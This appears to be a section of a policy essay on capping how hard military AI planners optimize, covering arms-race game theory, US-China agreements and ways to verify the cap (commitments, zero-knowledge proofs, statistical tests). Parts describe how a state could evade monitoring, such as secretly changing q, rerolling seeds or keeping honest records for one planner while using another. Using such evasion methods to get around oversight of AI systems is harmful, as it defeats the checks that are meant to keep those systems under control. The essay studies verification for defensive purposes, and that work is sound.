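*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that dropping safeguards to win the race makes every country less secure. Abiri disputes that a lead lasts, that safeguards slow development much, and that racing ahead without them improves national security. As evidence against a lasting lead, Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months.

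A short lead makes racing less attractive in the repeated game. A rival that copies an advantage after T rounds ends it, as does one that discovers cheating after T rounds, so the same condition applies. With a = 3, s = 1 and a lead of 13 months, racing is not worthwhile for a government that values next year's results at least 53 percent as much as this year's, as most governments probably do. But 13 months is long enough to fight and win a war, and a lead in campaign planning could last longer, because Abiri's figures describe AI systems in general and armies keep their planners secret.

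Abiri's second point applies less well to a cap. Clear rules may speed up an industry by reducing uncertainty, but a cap works by ruling out plans. This makes the AI less effective unless the excluded plans would not have helped, or looked good because of errors in the simulator.

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China: the other side may win it, it may cause a war, and humanity may lose control of the resulting systems. The risk of war arises partly because AI is harder to count than missiles and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Each government could conclude that it is ahead and go to war expecting to win. A state might also be quicker to fire in a crisis if it feared, even wrongly, that a rival's AI could find and destroy its nuclear forces.

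They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If so, an American race to build it first might prompt China to start racing too. This resembles the second game above, in which each side does what it expects the other to do. Their argument concerns systems far beyond current planning tools, though, and a state could race to build planners for conventional war without seeking superintelligence.

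Smaller wars could add pressure. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that states at war may favour fast deployment over safety when short of time and resources. They call this plausible but highly conditional, because it depends on how much safety measures reduce performance, and because armed forces also value reliable and predictable systems. They think it likely that such wars will speed up military AI competition by showing what the technology can do. One successful uncapped campaign in a regional war could convince larger powers that a is high, even if it succeeded by luck.

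### Limits for nuclear command only

Some limits may be in each side's interest even if a general cap is not. In nuclear command, s is enormous, since one mistaken launch could destroy both countries. The advantage a may be small for a state whose submarines can retaliate after any attack, because the state does not need to decide in seconds. Such a state would restrain its software whatever its rival did, and a treaty would mostly formalize limits that both sides already wanted.

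Not every nuclear power is in that position. Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep humans in launch decisions. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automation and suggest that weaker states losing ground might find automation attractive. A state that fears losing its leaders and missiles in a first strike gains much more from an automatic response, so its a could exceed even a very large s.

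Limiting optimization only in nuclear command would also miss some nuclear risks, because a conventional planner that sends bombers past an enemy's missile bases can start a nuclear crisis without any authority over nuclear weapons. A cap on dangerous classes of action would have to include such plans, but armed forces would be most reluctant to give up an advantage there.

### What governments have agreed

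As of the end of November 2026, none of the main national strategies or international agreements on military AI limited how hard an AI planner may search for the best plan. They dealt with the speed of adoption, human approval, and weapons that choose their own targets.

American strategy rewards speed. The Department of War memorandum of January 2026 required every military department and combatant command to name at least three AI projects within 30 days, and put the department's AI office in charge of ranking them by speed and impact. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the memorandum's instruction to treat cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables". Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that this measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability or performance. Ranking projects by speed doesn't rule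 out a limit on optimization, because an armed force could adopt a quantilizer as quickly as a maximizer, but it gives nobody a reason to prefer the quantilizer.

Chinese statements put more emphasis on control. China's 2021 position paper on military AI urged major countries not to seek absolute military advantage. This comes closer to a limit on strength than most official language does, but the paper did not define such an advantage. In November 2026 Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But China's armed forces have also sought to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries, says Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control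 of military SI*.

The two countries' clearest shared position is that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed in November 2024. The game predicts that rivals will accept this kind of limit most easily.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi widened the discussion by agreeing to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. An investor quoted there asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would answer on each side. Before the next meeting, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods might help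 rivals compare how hard their planners search, but neither government has proposed that use.

After the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement on human involvement will work.

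Even a strict version of that agreement would not limit how hard planning software optimizes. Software could search a million plans, rank plan 101 first, and present it to an officer who approves it within a minute. Officers may defer to the machine, as War on the Rocks warned, and Liao wants clear rules on which decisions must stay with people. Human approval might lower s if officers often caught dangerous plans, but it would not limit the search that produced them.

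At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration that affirmed human responsibility for weapons that use AI. The United States and China did not sign.

Negotiations on autonomous weapons have gone on for longer, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Before the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 states supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing a Guardian report, attributes the talks' failure to Russian objections.

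Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets, so any resulting rules would probably not cover an AI that only recommends plans to a commander.

Even rules that covered planning software might not favour limits on optimization. According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. If governments applied that standard to planning software, a quantilizer could fail because it picks plans at random, even though officers could read every plan on its list in advance. A maximizer that always gave the same answer to the same question might pass, even if nobody had foreseen its plan.

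## Whether a limit on optimization could be verified

Two governments that prefer mutual restraint each need to know whether the other is keeping its cap on optimization, because an agreement that would otherwise hold can fail if they are slow to detect cheating. A cap is harder to check than most weapons because it is a feature of a calculation rather than a physical object.

### What an inspector would have to confirm

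The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts told them apart by using a detector to measure their neutron emissions. They argue that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that AI has no equivalent. Research into the inner workings of neural networks does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

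For a capped planner, an inspector would have to confirm five things.

| What to confirm | Why it is harder than counting missiles |
|---|---|
| The base distribution matches how officers choose plans | Only the inspected state holds the records behind the probabilities |
| The utility function is the declared one | A small change in the weights can reorder the plans |
| q is the agreed number | An operator can change it in moments and change it back before the next visit |
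| The planner draws at random | Any single plan from the top group could come from an honest draw or a rigged one |
| The inspected program is the one in use | Copying software costs almost nothing, and a second planner can run in another building |

An inspector would have to check the base distribution as well as q and the random draw. Suppose a state wants to use plan 101, which no officer has ever proposed, and declares a base distribution that gives the plan a probability of 10 percent. If plan 101 ranks first, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will choose it every time. An inspector who checked only q and the random draw would find nothing wrong.

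To build a hundred extra missiles, a state needs factories, fuel and months of work, all of which leave traces. Changing q from 0.1 to 0.01 only requires editing one number, but it makes the planner in the 100-plan example take the best doctrinal plan every time.

### Catching a cheat in the 100-plan example

With q = 0.1, an honest planner chooses each of the ten best plans 10 percent of the time. It chooses the top-ranked plan twice in a row with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, while a maximizer restricted to the same list always does. An inspector who began with a 10 percent suspicion of cheating and then saw a planner choose the top-ranked plan twice in a row should be about 92 percent sure that it is cheating.

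Two top-ranked choices in a row are weaker evidence if the inspector has been watching for a long time. Over 100 operations, an honest planner has about a 60 percent chance of producing at least one such pair. An inspector who treated every pair as a violation would accuse many honest states, so the test has to specify in advance which operations count.

Subtler cheating takes longer to detect.

| How the state cheats | Record that would expose it | Chance that an honest planner produces this record |
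|---|---|---|
| Always takes the top-ranked plan | Top-ranked plan in 2 operations out of 2 | 1% |
| Uses q = 0.05 | One of the five best plans in 7 operations out of 7 | 0.8% |
| Takes the top-ranked plan on purpose in one operation out of five, and draws honestly in the rest | Top-ranked plan in at least 11 operations out of 50 | 0.9% |

The third test would still miss the cheating state 13 percent of the time, and few states fight 50 campaigns. A state that cheats only once, in the battle that matters most, leaves almost no statistical evidence, because an honest planner also picks the top-ranked plan in one operation out of ten.

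All three tests require the ranking, because an inspector who knows only that the state used plan 37 and then plan 62 cannot tell whether either was the best available. But disclosing the ranking also lets the rival learn which ten plans to prepare against, and that preparation can raise the harm from those plans far above its historical average. The state could withhold each ranking until the operation is over, but old rankings still reveal what the scoring formula rewards, which helps a rival predict the next one.

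### Inspection that reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this kind of conflict is the main obstacle to arms control in general. In their model, one state may arm in secret and another may monitor it. An agreement between them has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency.** Monitoring must catch cheating often enough that cheating does not pay.
- **Security.** Monitoring must not reveal so much that the other side would gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement.

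No agreement is possible if the first requirement demands more openness than the second allows. If monitoring revealed only whether each side was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect.

The historical cases fit the model. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the most successful naval agreements limited large warships, which rivals could count through ordinary espionage. Broader limits would have required inspections, which Britain resisted because it feared inspectors would discover its military weaknesses. The arms races in these cases and in the Cold War account for almost 40 percent of the world's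 arming over the past two centuries.

Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worst for capabilities that are small, quick to deploy, similar to civilian products, or kept near other secrets. A planner's search setting has all of these features. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives a physical parallel, in which a state has to reveal where its bases are to prove that they don't hold a weapon. The planner's case is arguably worse, because a ranking reveals how the state weighs its options as well as individual facts like a base's location.

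Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the model to AI and describes a feedback loop in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, leaving the other side uncertain. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis tools may not help, because software that detects violations from limited data can also infer secrets from it. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year for a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which needed inspection most.

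Daley's remedy is to design monitoring so that evidence of compliance can be separated from all other information and the inspected state can confirm what information left the site. For a planner, this means showing that a plan was drawn at random from the top tenth without revealing the other nine plans. Cryptography offers some ways to attempt this.

### Committing to a program and a random seed

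A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. Anyone can compute it from the file, but nobody can recover the file from it or find a different file with the same fingerprint. Software that picks at random usually starts from a number called a *seed*, and the same program with the same input and seed should make the same choice. Two rivals could combine these tools as follows:

1. Each state publishes a hash of its planner, including the base distribution, the utility function and q, and a hash of a long list of secret random numbers.
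2. The rival replies with its own list of random numbers.
3. For each decision, the planner adds the next number from each list and uses the sum as its seed. Neither side could have steered the sum, and the rival cannot predict it.
4. Years later, or when challenged, the state discloses the program, its numbers and its records. Inspectors check them against the hashes and run the program again.

The second list matters because a state that chose its own seeds could keep trying new ones until the top-ranked plan came up. At q = 0.1 this would take ten tries on average, and the disclosed record would look honest.

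Publishing hashes is easy, but reproducing the run exactly is harder because different chips round numbers differently. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system for language models that records the seed and sampling rule in a receipt, so that a user can check an output against them. Its developers tested the system on two computers with the same type of Nvidia chip, and all 10,000 runs matched exactly. Results on an older chip differed slightly. An inspector would therefore need the same type of chip as well as the program.

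Commitment proves that a past choice followed the declared rules, but only after disclosure. Disclosure during a war would be dangerous, and disclosure afterward may be too late to matter. A state could also run the planner, dislike the result, record the operation as cancelled, and try again with the next seed. It could even keep perfect records of one planner while using a different one to fight the war.

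### Proofs that keep the ranking secret

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In principle, a state could prove that the committed program, with the agreed q and seed, drew a particular plan from its top tenth, without revealing anything about the other plans to its rival. This would remove most of the conflict between transparency and security for this check.

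Researchers have built proofs of this general kind for language models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that proves a model with committed weights (the numbers it learned in training) produced a given text from a given prompt. The proof covers random sampling and uses a seed that the operator did not choose. *Sable* also discusses FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to combine hidden weights with proofs of random sampling.

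| System | Model size | Reported cost | Checks random sampling | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times as long as running the model | Yes | No |
| FlashProve, as Solberg describes it | 401 billion parameters | About 111 tokens (pieces of words) per second on one chip | No | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion parameters in the main test | 450 seconds of chip time for one proof | Claimed | Claimed, with part of the secrecy proof unfinished |

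The developers reported these figures themselves, except those for FlashProve, which come from a competitor. None of the three systems has yet been shown to do everything a capped planner needs at a large scale. A quantilizer's restraint comes entirely from its random draw, so a proof that doesn't check the sampling could confirm the plans' scores but not that the cap was applied.

Proving times have fallen quickly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that older methods would need weeks to generate a proof for a 2,000-token answer. Sable proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for about six cents. If the same ratio of proving time to running time held for a planner that works for one minute, the proof would take 41 to 50 minutes, and the state could compute it after giving its orders.

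Sable's limits matter more to an army than to a company. Its proofs reveal intermediate results of the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would give away secret weights. The proofs can also expose prompts, which for a military planner would contain the mission and the positions of its forces. The operator also has to run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and that version's most likely next token differed from the original's in about 14 percent of cases. These systems prove only the language model's part, so a military planner would also have to prove the results of its combat simulator, which may run hundreds of plans many times each.

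*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method that checks only part of the calculation. The operator commits to all the intermediate values, then reveals some of them for checking. On a model with 7 billion parameters, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with the older system zkLLM. But each check reveals some of the model's weights.

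Even a perfect proof would show only that the software drew its plan honestly in one particular run. The state could then carry out a different plan. If inspectors could see the mismatch, the state could reply that its commander had overruled the software, as commanders are supposed to be able to do.

### Statistical checks on the draw

Rerunning a language model often fails to reproduce its output exactly, even when nobody cheats. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking its most likely next token, and produced 80 different answers. Their method, Token-DiFR, tolerates such small differences. The operator and the inspector use the same random seed, and the inspector runs a trusted copy of the model over the operator's text to work out which token it would have chosen at each position. Where the two choices differ, the inspector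 measures the gap between the scores the trusted copy gives them, then compares the average gap with those that honest operators produce.

When operators were honest, more than 98 percent of their tokens matched the inspector's. The method detected a compressed version of the model almost perfectly within 300 tokens, and it adds no work for the operator.

The experiment closest to changing q involved *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a language model picks something other than its most likely token. With one of the two main models, the method had difficulty detecting a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 when honest operators used a mixture of chips. It did much better when the operator and inspector used the same hardware. A small change in q would probably also be the hardest kind of cheating to detect.

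Karvonen and colleagues also explain why checking the model's internal activity is not enough. Some methods take a fingerprint of that activity, but an operator could write any text, feed it through the model, and submit a valid fingerprint. Similarly, a state could choose plan 101 by other means, run it through the approved planner, and show that the planner had processed it. Sharing the seed lets the inspector check whether the planner actually chose the plan.

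The obstacle to inspecting a military planner is that the inspector needs a working copy of the model, and a rival with a copy could predict the planner's choices and search for weaknesses, as KataGo's attackers did. The two sides could give the copy to a neutral body if they trusted that body to keep it safe from both of them.

Spot checks work against repeated cheating. If the neutral body examined 5 percent of decisions chosen at random, it would have a 92 percent chance of examining at least one violation by a state that cheated 50 times, but only a 5 percent chance if the state cheated once.

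### Watching the hardware

Inspectors could also collect evidence from the machines. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organization FAR.AI on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reviews two ways to do so, one of which relies on the ability of some modern processors to issue a signed statement of which program they are running. This would address the last item on the inspector's list, but the method requires trust in whoever designed the chip and manages its keys, and current versions offer limited protection against physical tampering. The report considers such statements insufficient on their own against a government, because a state controls its own data centres.

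The other way is to attach sensors that record power use and similar signals. Sensors are harder for software to fool, and they reveal less because their readings are coarse, but that also makes them useless for checking q. A sensor might distinguish training a model from running one, but changing q from 0.1 to 0.01 doesn't affect which of the two is happening.

### Limiting computing power instead

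Governments could limit computing power and hope that this also limits optimization. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every AI training run above a certain size. Large runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so they are fairly visible. But monitoring them would also reveal how quickly a state can mobilize its computers and which sites do military work. Daley regards training compute as a useful warning sign for now but not a permanent measure, because algorithms become more efficient and models can gain abilities by computing for longer during use.

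A planner's cap applies when the planner is used, so a limit on training barely affects it. A limit on computing during planning would be more relevant, but it cannot distinguish a quantilizer from a maximizer with the same list of 100 plans, because both have to score every plan and differ only in which one they then pick.

Such a limit can restrict how many plans a state compares. As noted earlier, a planner that takes the best of *n* human-like plans is at most *n* times as likely as officers to choose any given plan. If a state had only enough computing power to test 300 plans per decision, that ratio would be loosely capped at 300. The cap holds only if the plans come from a human-like distribution, and a more efficient search need not draw them that way. The cap also weakens as software improves. With a simulator 100 times as fast, the same computers could test 30,000 plans per decision.

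*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues more broadly that American policy came to treat the computing power used to train a model as a measure of how dangerous it is, and so overlooks small models built for specific military tasks. Ukraine's armed forces use models with millions of parameters, about 1,000 times smaller than the smallest large language models, on modest portable computers. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, can be used to train software to find radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. An American order from 2023 set its computing threshold at 10²⁶ operations, far above what such systems need.

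Both examples recognize targets and do not plan campaigns, so they show only that military usefulness does not depend on size. The Generals.io and Stratego programs described earlier are closer to planning, and both beat top human players after training that took little computing. But campaigns lack the fast, exact simulators that made this possible, and a planner built on a large language model would need far more computing. A compute limit might therefore catch general-purpose planners but miss specialized ones. Gupta and Reddie would prefer tests of what a system can do, but rivals would have to give one another's testers access to their planners, which secrecy prevents.

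### Programs that read each other

Inspection would matter less if each planner could check the other and act on what it found. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium* in 2004. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

The prisoner's dilemma from the previous section shows how this works. With a = 3 and s = 1, mutual restraint gives each government zero, a race gives each −2, and removing a cap alone gives 2. Suppose each submits this program:

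*If the other program is identical to this one, keep the cap. Otherwise, remove it.*

If both governments submit it, both keep their caps and get zero. If one submits anything else, the other's cap comes off, and the government that switched can get −2 at best. So neither gains by switching, even if they play only once. Unlike the threat of punishment in a repeated game, this response takes effect before the cheater gains anything.

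Requiring identical text is impractical because two armies would never write the same software. A program could instead run the other program to see what it would do, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 solution is a program that keeps its cap with some small probability without simulating the other, and otherwise copies what the other program would do against it. At a probability of 5 percent, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. A rival that always removes its cap would then get −1.8 on average, which is worse than the zero it would get by keeping it.

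Secret military software meets few of the assumptions. Each side would have to show the other its real program, which the rival could study to prepare against the planner. The program would have to stay unchanged between the reading and the war, but an operator can change q in moments. The program would also have to control what the army does, but both governments insist that humans make the important decisions. Zero-knowledge proofs might one day let a state prove how its program would respond without showing the code, but they would not prove that the army would use that program.

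### What the nuclear comparison can teach

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies do much of the development, and that software is hard to detect. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, shows which methods will not work, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

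Advanced chips resemble nuclear material in some ways, since few factories make them and inspectors could count them. But q is more like a missile's target. In 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that their countries would stop aiming strategic missiles at each other. Neither side could verify this, and crews could have restored the old targets within minutes. Like that agreement, a declared value of q might be little more than a gesture of goodwill.

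Hatz cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues on the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A common limit on q could meet the same objection, because it favours the side with better doctrine. If one army's ten best plans are much stronger than the other's, the second army starts at a disadvantage and, under the same q, is not allowed to search for new plans to catch up.

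### What rivals could still check

Coe and Vaynman's model gives some grounds for optimism, because inspection can make cheating not worth the risk without catching every violation. Several incomplete checks might achieve this together, especially if the cap reduces each side's strength only slightly and leaves each with little to gain by cheating.

The simplest check does not require ranking plans. A capped planner can choose only plans that appear in its doctrine, so even one operation unlike anything in doctrine is evidence of cheating. A rival with the manual could look for such operations using its own satellites. However, a commander's improvisation could look the same, and this check cannot detect a state that always chooses its best doctrinal plan.

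Rivals could also test planners in peacetime on invented scenarios. Each side would bring its planner and a fictional country and doctrine, and inspectors would watch a few hundred draws with the full ranking in view. This would give them ample evidence about the draw while revealing less about real plans, although they might still infer the weights in the formula. The test would confirm that the software can keep to a cap, but not that the army would leave the cap on in war. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the nuclear test ban. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

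States also have their own reasons to build these tools. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that AI developers want proof of which model is running so that they can guard against insiders and tampering. A defence ministry could use sealed logs and committed programs to check that its own officers had not lowered q. It could do this without showing a rival anything, and the records would already exist if an agreement ever required them.

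Finally, rivals could limit what planners may do instead of how they search. They might agree to keep bombers out of a strip along a neutral border, or to announce exercises above a certain size. Each side could check much of this from outside, as navies once counted battleships. Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. Such limits miss any harm that nobody thought to list, as does a cap on only the dangerous classes of action.
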